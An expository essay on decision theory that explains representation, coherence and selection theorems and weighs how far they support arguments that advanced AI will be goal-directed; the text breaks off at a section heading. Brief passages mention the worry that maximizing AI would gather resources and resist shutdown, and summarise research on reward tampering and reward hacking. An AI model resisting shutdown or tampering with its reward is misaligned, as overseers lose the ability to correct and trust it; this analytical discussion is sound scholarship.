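# Representation theorems, coherence theorems and selection theorems for agents

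## Preferences, policies and three kinds of theorem about agents

In decision theory, a representation theorem shows that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if it were maximizing some function, usually an expected utility. An agent here is anything that chooses between options, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a piece of software. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known representation theorem in 1944. Their theorem describes agents that obey the axioms, but it doesn't imply that an agent that breaks them will suffer for it, or that such agents are rare. Philosophers, economists and artificial intelligence researchers have since tried to establish both claims, and people often confuse their results with the original theorem.

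### The vocabulary

A preference is a comparison between options. Someone who prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday destination finds Bangkok more worth choosing, whatever she thinks of holidays in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines strict preference and indifference using the relation "at least as preferable as". An agent strictly prefers one option to another if the relation holds in that direction only, and is indifferent if it holds in both. Many economists define preferences in terms of choices, so that preferring Bangkok just means being disposed to pick it. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. The two readings differ when an agent has no settled judgement about two options but has to pick one anyway.

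Most real choices are between chances of things. A lottery (some authors say "prospect") is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 3/4 chance of a trip to Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of a trip to Amsterdam. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

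$$EU(L) = p_1 u(o_1) + p_2 u(o_2) + \dots + p_n u(o_n)$$

Suppose our traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and set $u(\text{Amsterdam}) = 0$ and $u(\text{Cardiff}) = 1$. If she is indifferent between Bangkok and the lottery just described, then Bangkok gets $1/4 \cdot 0 + 3/4 \cdot 1 = 3/4$. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, and with 1 and 5 at the two ends, Bangkok would get 4. But Bangkok is three quarters of the way up on either scale, and the averages would be meaningless without such positions. The encyclopedia illustrates this with two lotteries, one an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, the other an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. Their averages are 3 and 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, above the first.

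An agent's preferences concern what it would rather have, while its policy is a rule that gives its action, or its probability of taking each action, in every situation. For example, "carry an umbrella when the sky is grey, and leave it at home otherwise" is a policy for an agent whose only decision is whether to carry an umbrella.

Machine learning researchers usually model the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state $s$ and action $a$, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that the next state will be $s'$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. There is usually also a reward for the agent to accumulate, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent goals instead. Its example is a maintenance robot that has to either fix a faulty machine or find an engineer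 and alert them. "Machine broken" and "machine working" might be two of the states, "attempt the repair" an action, and 0.7 the probability that the attempt leads from the first state to the second. Which policy is best depends on the probabilities. The robot does better to look for an engineer if the repair is hard, and to attempt the repair if engineers are scarce. Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best one. If the best policy succeeds 80% of the time and the robot's succeeds 72% of the time, its regret, as a fraction of the best, is 0.1.

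A strategy is dominated if it is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. For an agent that cares about money, paying $20 for a contract it could have kept for free is dominated.

Finally, a selection process keeps some agents and discards others according to some criterion. *Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), an introductory essay, gives two everyday examples: a researcher who scraps some designs and keeps others, and a market in which traders thrive or go bankrupt. The criterion need not be anything the agents want; for example, a trader may care mostly about prestige in a market that rewards only money.

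### A trader with circular preferences

A trader might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and people can arrive at such preferences for understandable reasons. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 who might get any of three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The difference in pay between neighbouring ranks is small, so the academic goes by prestige and prefers A to B and B to C. The difference in pay between A and C is large enough to outweigh prestige, so the academic prefers C to A. Majority voting can produce the same cycle. If a third of the voters rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

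One can make three claims about this trader, each of which goes further than the one before.

No utility function fits her preferences, because it would need $u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)$, and no number is greater than itself. For a finite set of options, a utility function that records the agent's ordering exists exactly when her preferences are complete (she can compare every pair) and transitive (if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A). For lotteries, von Neumann and Morgenstern add further axioms and prove that the agent acts as if she were maximizing the expected value of a utility function. Their theorem assumes the axioms and concludes that such a function exists. The agent need not compute or store it.

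It follows that only an error in the proof could refute the theorem; no experiment could. If someone found a real trader with circular preferences, the theorem would simply not apply to that trader. Experiments can test whether a particular agent obeys the axioms, and Richens and colleagues, citing earlier work, hold that current artificial agents do not. One can also dispute what the options are. If outcomes are described more finely, for example as "A, after having held B", a function might fit the trader after all.

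In Gustafsson's story, the dean makes her lose money through a series of trades. She starts with A and pays him $20 to exchange it for C, which she prefers. She then pays $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. She ends up with the contract she began with and $60 less. She preferred what she was getting at every step, but her strategy was dominated, because refusing every trade would have left her with the same contract and $60 more.

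This result depends on more than her preferences. She has to prefer each contract strongly enough to pay for it, somebody has to offer the trades in the right order, and she has to consider them one at a time. Suppose instead that she knows the whole sequence in advance, and that the first two exchanges are free and only the last one (from B back to A) costs $20. Then she can reason backwards. If she holds B, she will pay to return to A, because she prefers A less $20 to B. Exchanging C for B therefore means ending up with A less $20, and presumably she prefers C to that. So she will take C, stop there, and pay nothing. Gustafsson grants that foresight defeats the simple version of the pump, and he builds other versions meant to work on traders who look ahead. He also requires that the exploiter not rely on any knowledge the trader lacks, because losing money to a better-informed person need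 not mean that anything is wrong with one's preferences.

The general claim is that *every* agent that can't be described by an expected utility function is liable to follow a dominated strategy. The example of the academic's $60 does not establish this, because circular preferences are only one way to be such an agent. A single counterexample would refute the claim. It would have to be an agent that breaks one of the axioms and knows what trades are coming, but can still always avoid ending up with something worse than it could have had, without acting against its own preferences. The leading candidates are agents with gaps in their preferences. For some pairs of options, these agents neither prefer one option to the other nor are indifferent between them.

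**Traders like her disappear.** This claim needs assumptions about a process as well as an agent. In a market full of dealers like the dean, who offer all three trades all day, the circular trader goes bankrupt and the others stay. But with the same preferences, she does as well as anyone in a market where nobody offers B for C.

*Understanding Selection Theorems* gives an example with no exploiter. A researcher is testing two prototypes of a floor-cleaning robot. The first rates a mopped floor as cleaner with polish until the polish is on, then rates it as cleaner without, so it applies and removes polish indefinitely. The second polishes the floor and moves on to the next room, so the researcher keeps that one. The example depends heavily on the fact that the first robot's behavior reduces the number of rooms it cleans per hour, which is what the researcher is selecting for. If the robot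 instead cycled between three equally good places to park its mop and lost a few seconds a day, there would be little reason to scrap it. *Understanding Selection Theorems* makes the corresponding general assumption explicit, which is that agents bet some measurable resource and the environment selects them for how much of that resource they end up with.

The agent might also correct its own preferences, without anybody discarding it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists the conditions for this, using the example of a buyer who trades in circles between apples, pears and quinces. The buyer must be able to detect the circle in its preferences, and the realistic chance of loss must be large enough for it to bother. It must respond to the prospect of loss by becoming more consistent, rather than by concluding that losing money is good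 because each exchange was good. It must also be able to change its preferences. A developer with power over the agent could do all this instead. But she would want the agent's preferences to match her own anyway, so it is less clear that consistency gives her an additional motive.

Traders with circular preferences who are still in business can count as evidence against a claim about survival. Company boards and parliaments decide by majority vote, which exposes them to the voters' circle described above, yet they have lasted a long time under a good deal of competition. This is weak evidence, because we would also need to know how often the circle actually arises and what else majority voting is good for. But it is the right kind of evidence, because mathematicians can prove that if a process rewards certain behavior in a certain environment, the survivors will have a certain feature, but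 we have to observe whether a given market or training run meets that condition.

The feature can be something other than a utility function, such as information about the environment. Richens and colleagues assume competence instead of rationality axioms. For every goal in a large family, the agent's chance of success must be at least a fixed fraction of the best achievable chance. They prove that the policy of such an agent contains enough information to approximately reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves related results for agents whose regret is low on average over the tasks and whose actions may be partly random. Both papers assume an agent that already performs well. That some training process will produce such an agent is a separate premise, supported by test results.

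### What the argument about advanced AI needs

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a line of thought on which advanced AI will tend to be goal-directed, meaning that it will consistently do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The support comes from "coherence arguments", according to which any system that does not maximize expected utility is liable to needlessly lose things it values. Highly capable systems will not do this, the reasoning goes, so they will maximize expected utility and raise the same worries as any other maximizer, such as a tendency to gather resources and resist shutdown.

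The conclusion is about which systems will exist, so it needs a claim of the third kind, about which ones will survive selection by developers, training and competition. Yet people who make the argument often cite von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, or the similar one that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, both of which are about description. No utility function fits the trader, for example, but a developer can't infer from this whether the next AI model will resemble her.

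Adding the claim about loss helps only to a limited extent. On an AI Impacts page of which she is the primary author, Grace accepts that there is a pressure towards consistency but allows that it may often be too weak to matter. She thinks that in systems which already have something like preferences, this pressure generally makes behaviour more goal-directed. That seems reasonable, but it rests on a judgement about how such systems are likely to change, and the theorems do not supply that judgement.

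Even if every agent with circular preferences went bankrupt, many of the remaining agents would still violate one of the other axioms, so no expected utility function would describe them.

These gaps limit how much the theorems can contribute to the case, but they don't show that advanced systems will fail to maximize expected utility. Developers might build maximizers on purpose, or training might produce them for reasons unrelated to money pumps.

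### The three names

Authors use the names of these theorems differently. In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth (2021) uses the term for any result about what kinds of agent a process such as natural selection, machine learning or economic competition will favour in some broad class of environments. He includes coherence theorems and even results that don't mention selection, because he thinks a proof that one strategy dominates another is a reason to expect the better one to win out, all else equal. Nayebi uses "selection theorem" for results that derive internal structure from low regret, and contrasts these with the classical representation theorems, which rest on axioms of rationality. AI Impacts uses "coherence argument" and "coherence theorem" interchangeably.

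Here, a *representation theorem* is a theorem that any preferences satisfying given axioms can be described by some function, usually an expected utility. A *coherence theorem* is a theorem that any agent not describable as an expected utility maximizer is liable to follow a dominated strategy. A *selection theorem* is a theorem about which features agents will have if a process selects them for performance in a class of environments. A proof that all well-performing agents share some feature therefore counts as a selection theorem, even if it doesn't refer to a selection process. It is disputed whether any theorem meets this definition of a coherence theorem, but some authors also use the name for weaker results, such as a proof that a trader with circular preferences can lose money.

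## What a utility representation theorem proves

Expected utility is about two centuries older than von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Most people would rather have $100 than an even chance of $50 or $150, although the gamble also pays $100 on average. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people should average the satisfaction that money brings rather than the money itself, and that satisfaction grows with the logarithm of a person's wealth. Lara Buchak's chapter *Decision Theory*, in the *Oxford Handbook of Probability and Philosophy*, describes the problems this left unsolved: two people may get different amounts of satisfaction from the same sum, many outcomes aren't sums of money, and it is doubtful that anyone can find their exact utilities by introspection. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to derive utilities from an agent's choices between pairs of lotteries, if its preferences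 satisfy four axioms.

### The theorem and its proof

Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. Write $L \succsim M$ if the agent finds $L$ at least as good as $M$, and $L \succ M$ if it strictly prefers $L$. The expression $pL + (1-p)N$ stands for a lottery that leads to $L$ with probability $p$ and otherwise to $N$. The axioms are:

- *Completeness.* For all $L$ and $M$, either $L \succsim M$ or $M \succsim L$.
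- *Transitivity.* If $L \succsim M$ and $M \succsim N$, then $L \succsim N$.
- *Independence.* If $L \succ M$, then $pL + (1-p)N \succ pM + (1-p)N$ for every $N$ and every $p$ between 0 and 1.
- *Continuity.* If $L \succ M \succ N$, then there are probabilities $p$ and $q$, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that $pL + (1-p)N \succ M$ and $M \succ qL + (1-q)N$.

Independence means that if you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok, you also prefer a coin toss between Cardiff and staying at home to a coin toss between Bangkok and staying at home. Continuity rules out, for example, someone who would like an extra dollar but wouldn't accept any risk of death, however small, to get it.

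The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that

$$L \succsim M \iff EU(L) \ge EU(M).$$

One half of the proof is an easy check that anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility obeys the axioms. The other half constructs $u$ from the preferences.

Call the best outcome $b$ and the worst $w$. (If the agent is indifferent between these, it is indifferent between everything, and a constant utility function represents its preferences.) Independence implies that, between two gambles that can end only in $b$ or $w$, the agent prefers the one with the higher probability of $b$. For example, a gamble with an 80% chance of $b$ and one with a 60% chance have a 60% chance of $b$ and a 20% chance of $w$ in common. They differ only in the remaining 20%, which goes to $b$ in the first gamble and to $w$ in the second.

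Now compare any other outcome $o$ with these gambles as the probability of $b$ rises from 0 to 1. At 0 the agent finds $o$ at least as good as the gamble, and at 1 it finds the gamble at least as good as $o$, so there is a threshold between them. If the agent strictly preferred $o$ at the threshold, then by continuity it would still prefer $o$ at some slightly higher probability of $b$, so the threshold would be higher. The same reasoning shows that it can't strictly prefer the gamble, so by completeness it is indifferent. Let $u(o)$ be the probability of $b$ at the threshold.

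Finally, we can replace each outcome $o_i$ in any lottery with the gamble between $b$ and $w$ that the agent finds exactly as good. Independence, together with the other axioms, implies that the agent is indifferent between the original lottery and the new one. The new lottery can end only in $b$ or $w$, and its chance of ending in $b$ is $p_1u(o_1) + \dots + p_nu(o_n)$, which is the original lottery's expected utility. Since the agent prefers a higher chance of $b$, it prefers lotteries with higher expected utility.

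The proof also assumes, without stating it as an axiom, that a ticket with a 50% chance of winning a second ticket, which pays out half the time, is the same lottery as a single ticket that pays out a quarter of the time. Someone who enjoys the suspense of two draws would not see them as the same.

### Predicting a choice

Suppose a consultant is on her way to meet a client. The best outcome is arriving on time, which gets utility 1, and the worst is missing the meeting, which gets utility 0. Arriving half an hour late is somewhere in between. She would rather be half an hour late than take a gamble with a 60% chance of being on time and a 40% chance of missing the meeting. If the chance of being on time were 80%, she would take the gamble, and at 70% she is indifferent, so $u(\text{late}) = 0.7$.

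She can take the train, which is equally likely to arrive on time or half an hour late, or she can drive. If she drives, she will arrive on time if the bridge is open and miss the meeting if it is closed. The train has an expected utility of $0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.5 \cdot 0.7 = 0.85$. The expected utility of driving is the probability that the bridge is open. So we can predict, without having asked her about trains or bridges, that she will drive if that probability is 0.9 and take the train if it is 0.8.

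The prediction could be wrong. If she takes the train when the bridge is 90% likely to be open, either she has violated an axiom or we have described the outcomes badly (perhaps she hates driving). We have to decide beforehand what counts as an outcome, because otherwise we could redescribe the outcomes to make any behaviour fit some utility function.

The zero and the unit are as arbitrary here as they were for the holidays. If we multiply every utility by 100 and add 20, so that being late gets 90 and being on time gets 120, we predict the same choices. Any function $au + b$ with $a > 0$ also predicts them, and no other function does. For example, squaring the original utilities lowers the train's score to 0.745, so we would wrongly predict that she drives when the bridge is 80% likely to be open.

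This is the sense in which the utility function is unique. The consultant's preferences establish that being late is 70% of the way from missing the meeting to being on time, but not that it is 70% as good as being on time, because on the other scale the ratio is 90 to 120. We also can't compare her numbers with someone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who rank three holiday destinations identically and are both indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. For one, the trips might range from living hell to a dream come true, and for the other, from bad to quite bad.

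### Probabilities from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that the agent already has the probabilities. That is reasonable in a casino, where the odds are known, but the consultant may have no agreed probability for the bridge. Savage's theorem derives both her probabilities and her utilities from her preferences.

Buchak explains it with a cook who is making an omelette and has to decide whether to add a sixth egg that might be rotten. The cook is uncertain about the *state* of the world (the egg is good or it is rotten). An *act* is a function that gives an outcome for each state. Adding the egg, for example, leads to a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and to throwing everything away if it is rotten. The cook has preferences between acts, and some of these reveal her beliefs. If she would rather win a prize when the egg is good than win the same prize when a coin lands heads,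 then she thinks a good egg more likely than heads. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had described this method in 1926. With enough such comparisons one can pin down a number, and Savage proved that preferences satisfying his axioms determine exactly one probability function $p$, along with a utility function that is unique up to its scale and zero point, such that the agent prefers acts with a higher value of

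$$p(E_1)u(x_1) + \dots + p(E_n)u(x_n),$$

where the act leads to outcome $x_i$ if event $E_i$ occurs.

It is too strong to state this as an "if and only if", as people sometimes do, although von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem can be stated that way. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*, an introductory article, says that all the best-known representation theorems apply to agents whose preferences have "a sufficiently rich and coherent structure". Transitivity is a coherence requirement, but richness is a different kind of requirement, which an agent can fail without being at all confused. For example, one of Savage's axioms requires that whenever an agent strictly prefers one act to another, the states can be divided into events so unlikely that changing either act's outcome in any single event, to any outcome whatever, would not overturn the preference. This requires infinitely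 many states. A cook who distinguishes only a good egg from a rotten one, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, would break the axiom even if she always maximized expected utility, because neither event has a probability below 0.1.

Savage's theorem also requires preferences over every function from states to outcomes. One such function is an act that produces a good six-egg omelette exactly when the sixth egg is rotten, which nobody could actually perform. So Savage's axioms are sufficient for the representation, but not all of them are necessary. Von Neumann and Morgenstern get their "if and only if" because they assume in the set-up, rather than in the axioms, that the agent has preferences over every possible lottery.

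Savage's probabilities are unique only if a given outcome is worth the same to the agent in every state. *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg 2011) points out that the standard theorems misdescribe agents for whom this is false. Suppose a homeowner thinks a flood is exactly as likely as no flood, but money would be worth twice as much to her in a flood because she would need it for repairs. She will bet like someone who values money equally either way and thinks a flood is twice as likely as no flood. Savage's method would give her a probability of 2/3 for the flood, when she believes it is 1/2. We could try to fix this by making "$100 during a flood" a separate outcome, but then she would also need preferences about receiving $100 during a flood in a state where there is no flood.

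Richard Jeffrey objected to Savage's separation of acts, states and outcomes. In his theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms, the agent has preferences between propositions, and to prefer one proposition to another is to prefer learning that it is true. Buchak's cook would compare the news that she adds the sixth egg with the news that she doesn't. The value of a proposition $A$ is

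$$V(A) = p(S_1 \mid A)\,u(S_1 \,\&\, A) + \dots + p(S_n \mid A)\,u(S_n \,\&\, A),$$

where $p(S_i \mid A)$ is the probability of $S_i$ given $A$. This avoids the impossible omelette, but it makes the representation less unique.

We can describe someone waiting to hear about a grant as thinking success and failure equally likely, with utilities of 1 and −1. We can also describe her as giving success a probability of 3/4 and failure 1/4, with utilities of 2/3 and −2. Both descriptions give an average utility of 0. If we adjust the probabilities and utilities of all other propositions by the same rule, replacing $p(X)$ with $p(X)(1 + u(X)/2)$ and $u(X)$ with $u(X)/(1 + u(X)/2)$, the two descriptions rank all propositions in the same order. (This works as long as every proposition has a utility above −2 in the first description.) So her preferences don't determine whether she thinks success is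 more likely than failure.

An agent's preferences between news items don't always determine how she ranks propositions by likelihood, a ranking Savage gets from bets. On the kind of infinite domain Bolker uses, this ranking would be enough to fix her probability function, because two probability functions that rank all propositions in the same order must be the same function (Steele and Stefánsson 2015, *Notes to Decision Theory*).

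Rules other than expected utility also have representation theorems. Meacham and Weisberg mention theorems for the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky's theory of how people actually choose, and Buchak has given one for agents that are averse to risk in ways inconsistent with expected utility. So the fact that a rule has a representation theorem isn't in itself a reason to think that an agent does or should follow the rule. That depends on whether the theorem's axioms are true of the agent, or good advice for it.

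### What the description leaves out

Meacham and Weisberg compare an agent that merely fits the description to a cash machine. We can describe the machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, and that may fit everything the machine does even though no human teller is involved.

They also give an example in which the agent does have beliefs and desires, but not the ones the theorem assigns to him. Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty. His preferences somehow stay the same. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he prefers and chooses the action that keeps her safe. Because his preferences haven't changed, the theorem gives the same probabilities and utilities as before, which no longer describe his beliefs and desires.

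This matters for arguments that people *ought* to maximize expected utility, the most compelling of which come from representation theorems, according to *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*. The usual argument is that our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, and preferences that satisfy them fit some expected utility function, so we ought to maximize expected utility. But Buchak points out that the conclusion has two meanings. It can mean "given your utility function, maximize its expectation" or "be such that there is some utility function whose expectation you maximize". Satisfying the axioms is equivalent only to the second. In Meacham and Weisberg's example, drinking a glass of single malt whisky has the highest expected utility for Jones, but he pours it down the sink. If the rest of his preferences are suitably puritanical, they still fit some utility function, but that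 function isn't his own.

Closing the gap requires an extra premise that if a unique pair of functions fits an agent's preferences, those functions describe the agent's actual beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg call this premise Representation Accuracy and argue that it is either unsupported or trivial. As a psychological claim, it is unsupported because it concerns people whose preferences satisfy all the axioms, and we have never observed such a person. Subjects in Kahneman and Tversky's experiments reliably violated independence, and subjects in Lichtenstein and Slovic's reversed their preferences between gambles in ways that suggest they violate transitivity too. If we instead define beliefs and desires as whatever functions the theorem delivers, the premise is trivially true, but then nobody with beliefs and desires could fail to maximize expected utility, and there would be no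 point in advising anyone to maximize it.

The psychological part of this argument is about people. An engineer can sometimes check whether a computer program calculates expected utilities, so Representation Accuracy can be tested for some programs. But it still has to be tested, because the theorem doesn't establish it.

### Many belief functions for the same choices

The philosopher David Christensen proposed replacing Representation Accuracy with a norm. Under this norm, if you are more confident that the bridge is open than that it is closed, you ought to prefer staking a prize on its being open. He concluded that if your preferences satisfy the axioms and your beliefs line up with your preferences in this way, your degrees of belief must be the probabilities that the theorem derives.

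Meacham and Weisberg reply that this guarantees only that your degrees of belief are in the same *order* as those probabilities. Take the function

$$f(p) = \frac{1}{1-p} - 2,$$

with $f(1)$ set to infinity. It rises as $p$ rises, so it preserves the order. But if the consultant gives the bridge a 0.9 probability of being open and 0.1 of being closed, $f$ turns these into 8 and about −0.89. The values don't add up as probabilities do, and they can be negative or as large as you like. Now imagine an agent whose degrees of belief really are 8 and −0.89. When it makes a decision, it takes each degree of belief $s$, calculates $1 - 1/(s+2)$, and uses the result to weight the utilities. This gives back 0.9 and 0.1, so the agent will make exactly the same choices as the consultant. It doesn't have probabilities for beliefs, and it isn't maximizing expected utility relative to the beliefs it has.

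Lyle Zynda had described an agent of this kind in 2000. One might object that 8 and 0.9 are the same belief on two scales, like a temperature in Fahrenheit and Celsius. Zynda accepts this, and accepts that the only real features of an agent's beliefs are then those that every fitting description shares. It can be a fact that the consultant thinks the bridge more likely to be open than closed, but not that she thinks it nine times as likely. We can still require her ranking of likelihoods to obey some rules that the statistician Bruno de Finetti stated. For example, if she thinks A more likely than B, and C is incompatible with both, she should think "A or C" more likely than "B or C".

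Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much. We couldn't say that someone thinks one thing *much* more likely than another, or that one person is more confident than another. Yet such facts seem to explain behaviour. You hardly need to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but you might hesitate over whether to stake it on Bush or Dick Cheney being an alien. They suggest this is partly because your degrees of belief are far apart in the first case and close together in the second. Their evidence is how long a choice takes, which a preference ranking doesn't record. So anyone who finds the example convincing already accepts that evidence of an agent's beliefs can come from something other than its preferences.

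### Starting from beliefs, or stopping at choices

Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, takes the agent's probabilities and utilities as real and asks which preferences they require, reversing the usual order. He starts with dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer an act whose outcome is better in every state. He then extends this using cases where the agent should be indifferent, because an agent that should prefer A to B and be indifferent between B and C should also prefer A to C.

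Suppose a fair coin decides how two acts turn out. A has a utility of 5 on heads and 2 on tails, while B has 1 on heads and 4 on tails. A doesn't dominate B, because B is better on tails. But the two sides are equally likely, so swapping B's outcomes, to give 4 on heads and 1 on tails, shouldn't matter. A dominates this swapped version, so the agent should prefer A to B. This argument doesn't require calculating averages, though A's average utility (3.5) is also higher than B's (2.5).

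Swapping doesn't settle every comparison. If A has 6 on heads and 0 on tails, and B has 2 and 3, neither act dominates the other with or without a swap. We could add a principle that a unit of utility gained on heads makes up for a unit lost on tails. B would then be as good as an act with 5 and 0, so A would be better than B. A person who thinks it reasonable to play safe will reject this principle but can still accept the argument before it, which Easwaran regards as an advantage. His approach can also leave some acts unranked, such as a life in the army and a life in the priesthood, whereas the classical theorems assume completeness, meaning that any two acts can be compared.

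He doesn't claim to have refuted the traditional approach. His method explains why an agent that has probabilities and utilities should use them in a certain way, but it can't be used to show that an animal or program has them, because it starts from the assumption that the agent does.

Others reply to Meacham and Weisberg that beliefs and desires are nothing more than the pattern in what an agent does. On this view, having a certain belief just means that it is part of the best overall account of your behaviour. Buchak traces the idea from Ramsey to the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis. For Lewis, it is close to true by definition that rational agents maximize expected utility given their beliefs and desires. The story of Holmes would then be confused, because it makes little sense to insist that he wants Irene Adler in danger if he still reliably protects her.

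People violate the axioms, and we understand them anyway. Buchak therefore favours the account that makes the best sense of someone's preferences as a whole, allowing for exceptions. For example, if a woman usually gets up at 7 to go running but sometimes sleeps through her alarm, we still say that she prefers to exercise in the morning.

This seems a reasonable view of what beliefs are, but it doesn't support the stronger conclusion that people tried to draw from the theorems. Someone who knows that cockroaches are harmless may still leave the room rather than brush one off the desk. Meacham and Weisberg use this example to argue that beliefs are connected to fear, anger, perception and memory as well as to preference. The best overall account of a person should presumably cover all of these, so the functions that fit her choices are only one piece of evidence about what she believes. From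 choices alone, we can conclude only that an agent acts *as if* it had certain beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg object that in an argument about rationality, this conclusion merely repeats the premise that the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms. They are right about that argument, but the as-if description is still useful for prediction. It let us use a single indifference to work out when the consultant would drive.

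### Beliefs and the real environment

Even if the fitted probabilities are the agent's beliefs, those beliefs could still be wrong. Savage's axioms allow someone to be 99% confident that a fair coin will land heads, as long as their bets are consistent with this.

Richens and colleagues use this point to distinguish their world-model theorem from Savage's. One can use Savage's theorem to fit beliefs and a utility function to an agent's behaviour, but they argue that this doesn't show what, if anything, the agent has learned about how its environment works. Their example is a policy that gives every action equal probability in every situation. It may be possible to find beliefs and utilities that fit this policy, but a program can choose at random without knowing anything about its surroundings.

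The easiest way to fit the random policy is to give every outcome the same utility, which makes every action equally good whatever the agent believes. Savage excludes agents that are indifferent between everything, so his theorem wouldn't give this one a unique set of beliefs. But the argument also applies to agents that prefer some outcomes to others. A delivery robot might care a great deal about reaching a room and always head for the left-hand door because it is 95% confident that this door is unlocked. Its preferences can satisfy every axiom even if the door is bricked up.

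Savage's theorem is also difficult to apply to a trained agent in practice. Richens and colleagues note that the theorem requires a ranking of all the agent's possible actions, whereas a policy specifies only the actions the agent most prefers. If a robot always goes left, we don't know whether it would rather go right or stay where it is.

The classical representation theorems leave four things open:

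- whether an agent that breaks an axiom loses anything by it;
- whether any process would produce an agent that satisfies the axioms;
- what mechanism inside the agent produces its choices;
- whether the agent's probabilities match how its environment actually behaves.

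## Which outcomes the utility function may range over

We could predict the consultant's choice between the train and the car because "half an hour late" was the same outcome however she travelled. Suppose she tells us that being late by train and being late by car are different outcomes for her. Then we can no longer infer the utility of being late by train from the indifference we measured, which didn't involve a vehicle. The more differences we allow between outcomes, the less we can infer about one choice from another. If we allow every difference, we can infer nothing, and every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function.

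### A utility function for any policy

The most detailed outcome is a whole history, meaning everything the agent observes and does from start to finish. Take any policy that prescribes one action in each situation, and define

$$u(h)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one the policy prescribes,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An agent that follows the policy is certain to get a utility of 1, the maximum, so the policy maximizes expected utility. In a world without chance, only one history from a given starting point has a utility of 1. If there is chance, there is one such history for each way the chance events might turn out.

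This works even for the academic who lost $60 to the dean, although no utility function over contracts fits her choices. Her policy is to accept every exchange he proposes, so the history in which she pays three times and ends up with her original contract gets utility 1, and the history in which she keeps her money gets 0.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection in 2018 against the idea that advanced AI must be goal-directed because it will be coherent. AI Impacts explains his point this way: an agent could have a utility function that rates its actual history above every other, whatever it does. Coherence therefore doesn't rule out any behaviour, even behaviour that nobody would call goal-directed.

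Leike and colleagues' *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses the same construction to argue that a suitable reward function must exist if good behaviour is possible. Let $H$ be the set of histories in which the system behaves as its users intend. The reward function rewards the system every few steps if and only if its history belongs to $H$. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a version that gives reward only as long as the agent has followed a particular policy.

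The words "only as long as" matter when rewards add up over time. Suppose an agent's policy is to work for two steps, switch off at the third, and keep working if it is still on after that. If every step that agreed with the policy earned a point, whatever came before, the agent could get a higher total by disobeying once, staying on, and earning a point at each later step. If the rewards stop after the first deviation, the agent gains nothing by disobeying.

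In an example from the 2019 paper, an agent is meant to gather diamonds but can also tamper with the information on which its reward depends. A history-based reward prevents tampering by rewarding only one exact sequence of moves, which is up one step, then right, then a halt. The paper doesn't recommend this solution. A designer would rather reward completing the task and let the agent find an efficient way to do it. To write down the history-based function, the designer has to know the right moves already. Someone who wants to predict an agent's behaviour has the same problem, because the function only restates the policy in another notation and can't be used to work out what the agent will do unless we already know.

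Forbidding utility over histories wouldn't prevent this. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves it for Markov decision processes in which the reward depends only on the current state and action. The reward is 0 for any action the policy sometimes takes in that state, and −1 for any action it never takes. The policy is then optimal, and if it prescribes a single action in each state, it is the only optimal policy. For the policy "carry an umbrella when the sky is grey, and leave it at home otherwise", the reward is −1 for going out under a grey sky without an umbrella or under a blue sky with one, and 0 otherwise, regardless of whether the agent gets wet.

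The axioms, even independence, do little to prevent this. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) explains why. It argues that the most general way to define an outcome is as a history of interaction, because an agent's actions and observations are all the information it has about what happened. But a history includes the agent's action, so no history can result from two different actions. Independence constrains preferences between lotteries that share an outcome, and the lotteries attached to two available actions never share one. An agent can therefore violate independence and still choose between its actions without difficulty, though Hibbard warns that its choices may shift in unintuitive ways as its probabilities change.

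Hibbard regards this generality as an advantage. He wants to show that utility functions can express any ethical outlook, including a rule-based one, which they can do if the utility of a history depends on how many rules the agent broke and how serious those rules were. This generality gives a designer a good reason to use histories, but it also means that an observer learns little from finding that some function over histories fits an agent's behavior.

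### When two outcomes count as the same

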